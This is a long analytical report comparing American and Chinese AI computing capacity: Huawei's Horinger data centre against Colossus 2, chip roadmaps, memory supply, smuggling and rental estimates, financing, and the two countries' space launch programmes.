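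This method's estimates have been fairly close to other available figures. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, the model estimated 210.5 MW, while the water flow in the building's permit implies about 212 MW. Epoch AI's *Methodology* warns that a unit's real capacity can be half or double the estimate, depending on how its operator runs it, but the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the other figures the institute had for comparison.

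Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image shows what seems to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, coloured ghosting around the fans indicates that the blades were turning when the satellite passed. They found signs of use at three buildings. The fourth, in the west zone, seemed complete by September, and they expected it to start up by December.

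Only part of the 286 MW is used for computing. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, operators in the surrounding development zone have filled about 76 percent of their racks, and Epoch reduces its estimates to match. This puts the power in use at 170 MW for the three buildings now running and 216 MW once the fourth opens.

The chips are the least certain part of the estimate because nobody can see them from above. Cottier and Bye assumed that each building holds whatever Huawei was selling four months before it opened. On that basis, the campus has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, Huawei's main AI processor of 2025, and 8,000 of the older 910B, or about 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per chip, including servers and networking. Since a 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, the total is 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. This would mean that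 Horinger had taken about 11 percent of all the 910Cs sold by March 2026, which is plausible for one of Huawei's flagship sites.

The substation and backup generators provide a check that doesn't depend on fans. The substation can handle 304 MW and the generators 230 MW, according to the Spanish technology site Xataka. If those are the ratings of the equipment itself, they have to cover cooling as well as computers. For data centres not run by the biggest cloud companies, Epoch AI usually assumes that overhead adds 40 percent to the computers' power use. On that assumption, the substation would support about 217 MW of computers and the generators about 164 MW. Both are close to the figures adjusted for empty racks, so 286 MW looks like a ceiling.

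### Colossus 2 and the 7 percent

Colossus 2, in Memphis, belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which shares it with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* dates the purchase of a one-million-square-foot warehouse there to March 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, crews were clearing land next to the building from the end of February. By September they had installed 121 chillers, enough to cool 200 MW, and in October the first 110,000 Nvidia processors were running.

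| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing begins | October 2023 | February 2025 |
| First power | June 2025, 42 MW | October 2025, 239 MW |
| Months to first power | 20 | 8 |
| Mid-2026 | 170 MW (August) | 946 MW (June) |
| Months since land clearing | 34 | 16 |
| Next stage, projected | 216 MW, December 2026 | 1,531 MW, February 2027 |

Colossus 2, the American site, added about 61 MW a month, and Huawei's site in China added five. This comparison overstates the general American advantage in speed, because the builders of Colossus 2 started with an existing warehouse and Musk hurries more than most developers. But construction work explains little of Huawei's slowness. One building in the south zone was complete in February 2025 except for several cooling towers, but it started running only in May 2026. The images don't show whether it was waiting for chips, cooling equipment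 or customers.

Musk also avoided the wait for a grid connection. His company, xAI, put gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there. In late 2025 it accounted for two-thirds of the turbine orders at one supplier, Solaris, according to SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*. By May 2026 the site had no grid supply and about 1.3 GW of its own generation, mainly gas turbines and batteries, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*.

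Elon Musk presented xAI's Colossus 2 in January 2026 as the first AI site to use a gigawatt, months before it reached that level. Epoch AI found enough cooling for 350 MW and expected the rest by May, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026). The site reached 946 MW of IT power in mid-June, which is more than a gigawatt with overhead included.

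Cottier and Bye found that Horinger had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, or 81,000 H100 equivalents compared with 1,112,000. The gap is 14-fold because Colossus 2 had 5.6 times as much IT power and supported about 2.5 times as much computing per megawatt, since Nvidia's chips do more work with the same electricity. Even if Huawei had matched Colossus 2's IT power, Horinger would have had only about 40 percent of the computing capacity.

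Colossus 2 grew to 1,475,000 H100 equivalents by the end of November, so Horinger's computing capacity fell to 5.5 percent of Colossus 2's. The fourth Chinese building would bring that back to 7 percent. Huawei's chips are a source of uncertainty, but even the top of Cottier and Bye's range for Horinger is under 10 percent of Colossus 2's current capacity. Epoch AI doesn't expect the next building at Horinger to open until February 2028.

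### What speeds building up and what stops it

Chinese builders have a reputation for speed, and Huawei promotes it. The company says it can deliver more than 90 percent of a data centre's mechanical and electrical systems preassembled, cutting the wait for them from six months to three. It hopes to deliver whole AI data centres in four to six months, according to Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*. ServerNews' *Huawei представила четырёхуровневый 3D-ЦОД в качестве эталона для ИИ-кластеров* cites a report that Huawei's centre at Wuhu took about nine months to build, compared with the usual 18 to 24. But Epoch AI estimates that one building at Wuhu took 550 days, about 18 months, to become fully operational. Both Wuhu figures could be right if the shorter one excludes installing the computers and turning them on.

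American data centres take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to Epoch AI figures reported in GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Colossus 2 is at the fast end, partly because its owner supplied its own power.

Equipment and grid connections explain much of the difference. The IEA estimates that a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places, while transformers take two to three years and gas turbines around five. The wait for the grid has led developers to rush to on-site gas. But they have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the planned American projects, and a site that relies on its own turbines needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and swings in demand. High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts,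 is also scarce, and the IEA expects the shortage to last at least until late 2027.

Residents can stop an American project. In the second quarter of 2025, opposition over electricity prices, the environment and similar concerns blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion. Building in remote areas might avoid such opposition, but developers rarely do it. Of the 21 big American AI sites that the IEA counted as under construction in *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), all but two were no more than 65 kilometres from a city with 100,000 or more inhabitants. State governments often encourage construction, and at least 37 offered data centres tax incentives in late 2025. At Horinger, in China, builders demolished villages to make room for the campus.

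Shortages of labour are harder to document. Grid Status' *Hype or Hyperscale* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Oracle and OpenAI had delayed some projects because they lacked workers and materials, which Oracle denied. In February 2026 the operators had confirmed only two of the eight buildings at their Abilene site as running. By November the site had 824 MW of IT power, about what all eight would need, so any delay there was short.

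China's projects depend more on official plans, which can lead to too many data centres as well as too few. The state goal for 2025 was 105 EFLOPS of AI computing power (an EFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second), and officials reported 788 by June of that year. That figure does not show how many of the chips were in use. Senior officials, including President Xi, have since warned against overinvestment, and developers cancelled many projects in 2025.

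The empty racks around Horinger are an example of what the officials feared. Yet Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Huawei can't make enough chips for its customers at home. Idle sites and a chip shortage can exist together because local governments and small companies could put up buildings quickly, often far from users, while the best chips went to a handful of large buyers. A data centre without good chips can add to China's total floor space and power but contribute almost nothing to its ability to compete in AI.

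### Who pays

American companies are spending so much that their own income barely covers it. The largest cloud companies and their newer rivals planned to spend $715 billion in 2026, according to the IEA. That is 75 percent more than in 2025, and compares with slightly less than $600 billion invested in the whole American energy sector in 2024. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) lists plans of about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Not all of this spending is for AI or for sites in the United States.

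That money used to come from the companies' own operations. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at the same four companies and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. AI companies issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025. By late October the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). Shares tied to AI fell sharply in November, partly because investors doubted that the spending would pay off. In August, an Epoch AI study of Anthropic had concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That conclusion may still hold, since most of the sites due in 2027 are under construction and a shortage of financing would first affect those planned for 2028 and later.

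Chinese spending is smaller and harder to estimate. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, roughly what Amazon now plans to spend in three months. Alibaba has since promised to spend more. A comment in the online discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* put American companies' investment in 2025 at four to five times that of Chinese companies. This is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the fivefold gap in computing power that Tao reports.

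Epoch AI estimates the cost of every site at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks. Its figures of $6.4 billion for Horinger and $35.8 billion for Colossus 2 in June therefore reflect only the difference in power, not what Huawei paid. Huawei supplies its own chips, so its actual spending could be quite different.

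## From megawatts to computing power

Huawei's Horinger campus would have only about 40 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 even if the two sites had the same IT power. That figure comes from a division:

H100 equivalents = IT power ÷ IT power per H100 equivalent

The power needed per H100 equivalent includes the chip's share of the servers and networking around it. At Horinger, 170 MW powered 81,000 H100 equivalents in August 2026, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. At Colossus 2 in June, 946 MW powered 1,112,000 H100 equivalents, or 0.85 kilowatts each. If Huawei could fill Horinger with the Nvidia systems that SpaceXAI uses at Colossus 2, the same 170 MW would support 170,000 ÷ 0.85 = 200,000 H100 equivalents. Horinger's 81,000 are about 40 percent of that.

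Cottier and Bye rate Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 and B300 at about 2.5 H100 equivalents and Huawei's Ascend 910C at 0.76. A Blackwell chip at Colossus 2 accounts for about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power, about a third more than a 910C at Horinger, but does more than three times as much arithmetic. Its smaller transistors use less energy for each calculation.

The 40 percent figure applies only to these two sites and will change. Amazon's Indiana site, which runs mostly on the company's own chips, needs about 1.3 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, so Horinger gets about 60 percent as much computing from a megawatt as Amazon does. Huawei does much worse against newer chips. Nvidia claims that its next generation, Rubin, delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell. If that gain carried over fully to H100 equivalents, a site full of 910Cs would get less than a tenth as much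 computing as a Rubin site with the same power. It probably won't, since chip companies tend to quote their best case.

Using a chip's rated power in the formula gives an answer that is far too high. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the combined rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and cooling also need power. H100 equivalents compare chips by their peak speeds, usually in the 8-bit number format that AI companies now commonly use.

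### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's

In September 2026 Epoch AI compared Huawei's and Nvidia's published chip plans up to 2030. Huawei's main chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, can do 2 quadrillion operations a second on very low-precision (4-bit) numbers. Nvidia's B300 can do 13.5 quadrillion, nearly seven times as many. On 8-bit numbers, the 950 does about half as many operations a second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, so by this measure Huawei is four years behind.

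The 950 is newer than the 910C but has a lower rating, 0.5 against 0.76. This is partly because the 910C can't do 8-bit arithmetic natively, so analysts compare its 16-bit speed with the H100's. Huawei also shrank the two dies (pieces of silicon) that do the calculating from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, some of them for a shell company buying on Huawei's behalf. For the 950, Huawei depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, whose process is less mature. Defects fall at random across a wafer, so large dies fail much more often than small ones. If 70 percent of the dies for a 137-square-millimetre phone chip work, then at the same defect density only 0.7^(800/137), or about 12 percent, of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

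SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. American and allied export controls keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese substitutes until after 2030. Huawei's next two generations, the Ascend 960 and 970, therefore have to gain most of their speed from larger dies or more dies in each package. The full study describes a plan to double performance with each generation. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) cites a target of a sevenfold increase over two generations, after Huawei accelerated its roadmap in September, and credits some of the improvement to a design that favours low-precision arithmetic.

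The first Huawei chip to come close to the B200's peak speed should be the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. Nvidia's B200 arrived in late 2024, so the lag is again about four years. In the longer term, Huawei hopes to get round SMIC's limits with a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks layers of processor on top of one another. Huawei is trying it first on phone chips, which are small and run cool, and plans to use it in an Ascend chip in 2030. Nvidia reportedly expects to stack its own, denser dies in 2028. Stacking makes the defect problem worse because both layers have to work. At the same defect density as before, half of the stacks made from phone-sized dies would work, compared with about 1 percent of those made from 800-square-millimetre dies.

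Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind until at least 2030, and that the gap in arithmetic per chip will reach about 17.5-fold in 2027. The 17.5-fold figure may be too high because it appears to compare Nvidia's Rubin with Huawei's Ascend 950. According to ServerNews, Huawei now says that the version of the Ascend 960 for training models will be available in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. Rubin would be about nine times as fast as the 960. Nvidia can also face delays, and the densest racks of the chip after Rubin have reportedly moved to 2028. Changes like these could shorten the lag by some months, but hardly by years.

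Huawei compares better on price and memory speed. If the 950DT, the version of the 950 with faster memory, costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, a $40,000 B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same memory speed per dollar. Running a model for users often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, so Chinese chips are more competitive there than in training. In The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push*, Morgan Stanley analysts say that Chinese chipmakers are winning orders because customers can generate text with their chips at competitive prices.

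### Memory and the number of chips

By Epoch AI's median estimates, Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips. Adjusted for performance, Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's chips would provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of the uncertainty range.

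The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's output for now. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity, so Huawei has fitted its 2026 chips with whatever memory it could get.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
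| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM, smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

According to *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, only 16 percent of this year's Huawei chips use Chinese memory. That is true of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but the slower memory in half of the chips is probably Chinese too.

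Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share this year. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output of computing power would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and its chips have 2.7 times as much processing power per gigabyte, so it would produce nearly 200 times as much computing power. By 2028 Nvidia's advantage in HBM should fall to 11 times and its advantage in processing power per gigabyte should rise to nine times, which together give it about 100 times as much computing power. Better processors would then help Huawei more than additional memory would.

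These forecasts depend on CXMT's progress, which is uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that the number of wafers CXMT starts for HBM will rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. But only a fifth of the HBM3 it makes is usable, according to the Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. South Korean companies began shipping that generation in 2022. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Chinese HBM production would be 18 times its 2026 level, and Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents. Nvidia should make nearly 100 million in 2028. Smuggling wouldn't close the gap either. Even if Huawei got ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

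Processor dies seem to be a looser limit, at least at current volumes. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated that SMIC's advanced factories could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if they made nothing else. But those factories also have to make phone chips and processors for Huawei's Chinese rivals, and the larger dies on Huawei's roadmap will each use more silicon.

Other analysts come to similar results. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed much higher Huawei output, two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, and still arrived at only 4 percent of Nvidia's total in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. According to the Hudson Institute, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, put Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300 chips and American production at 6.89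 million, or 43 to 111 times as much. 80,000 Hours uses a ratio of about 50. IFP's ratio is higher than Epoch AI's 25 partly because IFP counts all American production, including the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

### How much computing power each country has

Huawei's chips provide only part of the computing power Chinese companies use. IFP estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100 equivalents in 2026 and will have 8.8 million in 2027, ServerNews reports. The total covers Chinese chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and capacity rented in foreign data centres. Chips designed by American companies will make up about 65 percent of the 2027 total.

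Rented capacity makes up about 1 million of the 4.6 million, and smuggled chips make up about 0.9 million, a fifth of the total. The remaining 2.7 million or so must be Chinese-made chips and legal imports.

Other estimates make the total believable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had about 2 million H100 equivalents on its own territory at the end of 2025. Adding 1 million for rentals and 1.1 million for this year's Chinese chips (Huawei makes about 80 percent of the national output) gives 4.1 million, and smuggling and imports in 2026 could plausibly account for the rest. In April the newsletter ChinaTalk counted about 2.7 million from chip shipments, smuggling reports and foreign rentals. Its follow-up, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, reached 2.8 million by estimating how much computing Chinese AI services need. The close agreement between the two is weaker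 evidence than it looks, because the second estimate involved a lot of guesswork.

Chinese figures can also be reconciled with IFP's. The research company IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur forecast 2,576.5 EFLOPS for this year, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. If they count 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics usually do, the total equals about 2.6 million H100s, almost exactly IFP's figure without rented and smuggled chips. If they count 8-bit operations, it equals only 1.3 million.

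Legal imports have been smaller than the rules allow. Nvidia sold China almost $18 billion worth of the H20, a chip it had weakened to comply with export controls, before the US government restricted it in April 2025. Those chips amounted to only about 220,000 H100 equivalents. In January 2026 the US government approved sales of the H200, which the Institute for Progress rates at almost six times the H20, but the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying it to protect its own chip industry. American officials said in July that shipments had been "trivial". Many H200s are reportedly sitting in Hong Kong. Chinese companies have instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year. These cards are normally sold for gaming and design, and they fall just under the limits.

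Smuggling is the hardest part to measure. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. The first started with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the likely sales of each, which gave about 700,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that authorities detect, which Epoch AI puts at 25 percent, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

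Trade records suggest that a large amount of restricted hardware reaches China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Individual documents show much smaller amounts. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that the American nonprofit C4ADS traced $13.4 million of Nvidia hardware along one route through Vietnam, India and Malaysia over four years.

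Renting was legal in most cases until Washington began requiring licences in November 2026. A Chinese company leases Nvidia servers in another country, sends its data there and brings the finished model home. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rentals supply a fifth of all Chinese computing power but a third of what can be used to train the most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100 equivalents. The second share is higher because rented chips sit in large clusters, while many chips inside China are in groups too small for the biggest training runs. Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94 percent of the foreign capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites with links to Chinese tenants.

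IFP's forecast for 2027 should be lowered for this reason. IFP made it before the new licence rule and assumed that rented capacity would grow from 1 million to 2.8 million. That growth accounts for over 40 percent of the expected increase.

A comparable American figure can be estimated from the world total. Epoch AI puts its estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents at roughly 3 percent of the global stock, which implies a total of about 22 million at the end of 2025. Nvidia's 2026 output adds 23 million. Epoch AI also estimates that 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including China's own chips. If the American share holds, the United States will have at least 32 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026, about seven times IFP's figure for China. The true number is probably higher, because this estimate excludes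 new chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. Google's supplier shipped about 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Estimates of the ratio of American to Chinese computing power range from five to 16, and they measure different things. The figure of 16 is IFP's estimate of the American advantage in computing power for training, though 80,000 Hours applies it to AI computing power in general. Counting by owner also widens the gap. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but that figure leaves out smuggled and rented chips.

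China's dependence on foreign chips will probably fall. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to supply 70 percent of the country's AI chips by the end of the decade, up from 42 percent in 2025, and UBS expects nearly 90 percent as early as 2028. But the Chinese share also rises when foreign chips stop arriving, so a higher share doesn't necessarily mean faster growth in computing power.

### Whether cheap power can replace better chips

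Huawei could in principle match better chips by using more electricity. Each H100 equivalent needs about 1.25 kilowatts more at Horinger than at Colossus 2. Matching the 1,112,000 H100 equivalents that Colossus 2 had in June would take about 2,300 MW of IT power, 1,400 MW more than the American site used. With cooling, the extra demand would be about 2 GW, and China added roughly 55 times that much firm capacity in 2025. But Huawei would also need almost 1.5 million 910Cs, more than three times as many as it can make this year.

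The same calculation for whole countries gives larger numbers but a similar answer. Running Nvidia's 2026 output takes about 20 GW of IT power at Colossus 2's efficiency. The same computing on 910Cs would take 48 GW, or 68 GW with cooling, and use about 590 TWh a year. That is close to a year's growth in Chinese electricity demand, so it would strain the grid for a while, but China adds capacity on that scale. Huawei would need 26 years to make the chips at its 2026 rate. The chips it makes this year will draw about 2.6 GW with cooling, roughly 2 percent of the firm capacity China added in 2025.

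A Chinese site needs about 2.5 times as much electricity as an American one for the same work, so their power bills are equal if Chinese power is 60 percent cheaper. The additional buildings, cooling and electrical equipment are a bigger expense. In Epoch AI's cost model they come to about $12 billion per gigawatt, so matching a one-gigawatt American site would add some $18 billion at American prices, and presumably less at Chinese ones. A government that wanted the result badly enough could pay that. IFP calculated that Chinese developers could use H200s to build supercomputers close to the best American ones for roughly 50 percent more money, if they could buy enough of the chips.

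Cheap Chinese electricity also doesn't help the one-fifth to one-quarter of China's computing power that is abroad. The servers in Johor, for example, run on Malaysian power.

Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. It argues that the performance of the whole system is what counts, and its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs so tightly that software can treat them almost as one machine. Nvidia's equivalent rack joins 72 Blackwell chips. On paper, the Huawei system has about 290 H100 equivalents to Nvidia's 180, but it would need about four times as much electricity, based on the rates of power use at Horinger and Colossus 2. Huawei plans to ship a system of 8,192 chips by the end of 2026 and one of 15,488 a year later.

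Epoch AI regards this as the area where Huawei is most competitive, with reservations. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei can't do that with 8,192 chips, so it arranges them in racks of 64 and groups of 1,024, and data moves more slowly the further it travels. This design suits models that activate only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Such models consist of many "experts", and spreading these over thousands of chips lets each chip hold fewer of them. The messages between chips are then tiny, 96 percent of them two bytes long by Huawei's count, so slow links do little harm. The slow long-distance connections would hold back other kinds of work, but Huawei hasn't published the measurements outsiders would need to judge by how much.

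Software matters as much as the wiring. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. But software can also improve faster than factories. On one Nvidia rack, changing the program that runs the model raised output from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens (fragments of text) a second per chip. Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips have a strong incentive to find similar gains on Huawei's, and to tell Huawei what they learn. Those gains would start from a small base, because all the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026 have about 60 percent of the rated capacity that Colossus 2 alone had by the end of November.

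## Space programmes and computing in orbit

Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, merged with his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. It owns the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis and plans to put AI data centres into orbit. In 2025 SpaceX launched 165 Falcon 9 rockets, while all of China made 92 launches. A comparison of the two countries in AI therefore has to consider the gap between them in space, and whether it matters yet.

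### Launches and what they carry

Launch totals vary slightly with the counting rules. Aviation Week's *SpaceOps* (2026), which uses Jonathan McDowell's records, put the world total for 2025 at 329 attempts. American companies made 195 of them, or 198 with three tests in which SpaceX's Starship came close to a full orbit. BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review* lists 193 American launches and 93 Chinese. The *Satellite statistics* page on McDowell's own website, Jonathan's Space Pages, lists only 181 American launches, apparently because it excludes the American company Rocket Lab's flights from New Zealand. China's space agency reports 92 Chinese launches, according to TRT World's *China logs historic high of 92 space launches in a single year*.

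| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Orbital launches, 2025 | 195 | 92 |
| Orbital launches, January to November 2026 | 158 | 85 |
| Payload mass, 2025 | 2,712 t | 338 t |
| Payload mass, 2026 to late September | 1,811 t | 215 t |
| Satellites launched, 2025 | 3,720 | 371 |
| Satellites launched, 2026 to late September | 2,617 | 345 |

Most of the mass and satellite figures come from Jonathan's Space Pages. Aviation Week gave a higher figure for American mass in 2025, 2,921 tonnes, but the lower one is closer to BryceTech's estimate of 2,700 tonnes for the whole world.

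The United States launched about twice as many rockets as China in 2025 and put up eight times as much mass. The average American launch carried about 14 tonnes of satellites, compared with less than 4 tonnes for the average Chinese launch.

China made 44 launches in the first half of 2026, 26 percent more than a year earlier, and accounted for all the net growth in the world total, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Prepares Massive Rocket Launch Surge as Commercial Space Sector Accelerates* (2026). That growth didn't last, and China needs eight launches in December to beat its 2025 record. The American total is falling, because SpaceX's Falcon rockets flew only 126 times in eleven months. At their pace until late September, both countries will put less mass into orbit than last year, about 2,500 tonnes for the United States and 290 for China.

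Most of the American lead in rocket launches comes from Starlink, SpaceX's own satellite internet network. Via Satellite (2026) reports that 122 of SpaceX's launches in 2025 carried Starlink satellites. American companies made 73 other launches that year. China made 19 launches for its two large satellite internet networks, Guowang and Qianfan, and also made 73 others.

Private companies made every American launch in 2026 except that of NASA's Moon rocket, the SLS. China's launches are harder to divide between state and private. The state-owned contractor CASC made 68 of them in 2025, and private companies flew eight of China's 25 types of rocket. ChinaTechNews classes 68 percent of Chinese launches in the first half of 2026 as commercial, which would be 30 launches. But private companies' rockets made only 13 of China's 85 launches up to the end of November, and CAS Space, an offshoot of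 the state's Chinese Academy of Sciences, made another seven. At least a third of the "commercial" launches must therefore have used state-built rockets, so the word seems to describe the customer more than the owner of the rocket.

### Reusable rockets

SpaceX can launch so often because it reuses the booster, the large first stage that lifts the rocket off the ground. It first landed a Falcon 9 booster in December 2015 and first reflew one in 2017. China recovered its first on 10 July 2026, when the booster of CASC's Long March 10B came down into a net on a ship. The private company LandSpace landed the booster of its Zhuque-3 on 18 August. Each of these rockets has flown only once this year, so China doesn't yet have a reusable rocket in regular service. Its first booster recovery came ten and a half years after SpaceX's.

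The American position is less secure beyond SpaceX. Blue Origin, owned by Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, first reused a New Glenn booster in 2026, but the launch failed. SpaceX's Starship is further along. It reached orbit in September, and in November SpaceX caught the returning upper stage at the first attempt. If SpaceX can do this routinely, it will be able to reuse the whole rocket, which no one has done with an orbital rocket. *The heart of Starmind* by Wall (2026) reports that Starship will replace Falcon 9 and that Musk is aiming for 30 launches a day by 2030.

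### Satellite networks

Starlink had 11,177 active satellites on 26 November 2026, or 65 percent of all active satellites in orbit, according to Jonathan's Space Pages. China's Guowang and Qianfan constellations together had about 506, or one for every 22 Starlink satellites.

Guowang is a satellite internet network owned by the state-owned China Satellite Network Group. Mediasat's *China launches 27th batch of GuoWang internet satellites* (2026) reports that it had 222 satellites after a launch on 9 October. A launch later that month and another on 9 November, described in Mediasat's *China launches 29th SatNet group for a planned network* (2026), should have brought the total to about 240. The plan for 2026 was to launch 310 satellites, and the operator has launched about 104. The network isn't open to subscribers yet.

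Qianfan is a commercial network backed by the Shanghai city government. Orbital Radar's *China's Satellite Internet* counted 248 of its satellites in late October, and Life.ru's *Китай вывел на орбиту ещё 18 спутников интернет-системы Qianfan* reports another 18 launched on 3 November, bringing this year's total to 158 against a target of 324. On 1 August, Jonathan's Space Pages listed 22 of the 239 satellites launched by then (about 9 percent) as failed, 16 of them from a single launch in October 2024. About 1.2 percent of Starlink satellites had failed before re-entry by the end of 2025.

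China's plans for later years assume far more launch capacity than it has now. China in Space's *China's Mega-Constellations Mega-Article* gives a target of 3,600 Guowang satellites a year from 2028. Even if all were the smaller type, which weighs about 695 kilograms, they would total 2,500 tonnes a year, more than seven times the mass of everything China launched in 2025. China can't reach that figure without reusable rockets, which is probably why state and private companies are both hurrying to build them.

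### The Moon

Both governments plan to land people on the Moon by 2030. NASA sent four astronauts around it on Artemis II, which took off on 1 April 2026 and returned ten days later. In February the agency had changed the next mission, Artemis III, to a test in Earth orbit and moved the first landing to Artemis IV, planned for 2028. NASA runs the programme and owns the rocket that carries the crew, but SpaceX and Blue Origin are building the landers. SpaceX's lander is a version of Starship that must refuel in Earth orbit from tankers that other Starships launch. SpaceX put off its Mars plans by five to seven years to concentrate on the Moon, and Blue Origin stopped its tourist flights for at least two years.

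China's programme is entirely a state project and aims to land astronauts on the Moon before 2030. In February 2026 engineers tested the escape system of the new crew capsule, Mengzhou, in flight, and landed the rocket's first stage softly on the sea. The full-sized Moon rocket, Long March 10, hasn't flown yet, although the related 10B has.

Neither country has yet flown its current crewed Moon lander in space. The United States plans to land up to two years before China, but in 2019 its target was 2024, while China has kept the same date since 2023. Either date could slip, so either country could land first. The Moon programmes matter to AI mainly because the rockets that could carry a lander to the Moon could also carry computers into orbit cheaply.

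### What has flown so far

The main attraction of orbit is sunlight. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night, is in sunlight almost all the time. Google says a solar panel there can produce up to eight times as much electricity as one on the ground. Manufacturers rate panels at 1,000 watts of sunlight per square metre. Sunlight in orbit delivers 1,361 watts, which over a year is equivalent to 11,900 hours at the rated output. American solar farms and rooftops get about 1,900 hours and Chinese ones 1,088, so a panel in orbit would produce about six times as much as one in the United States and eleven times as much as one in China.

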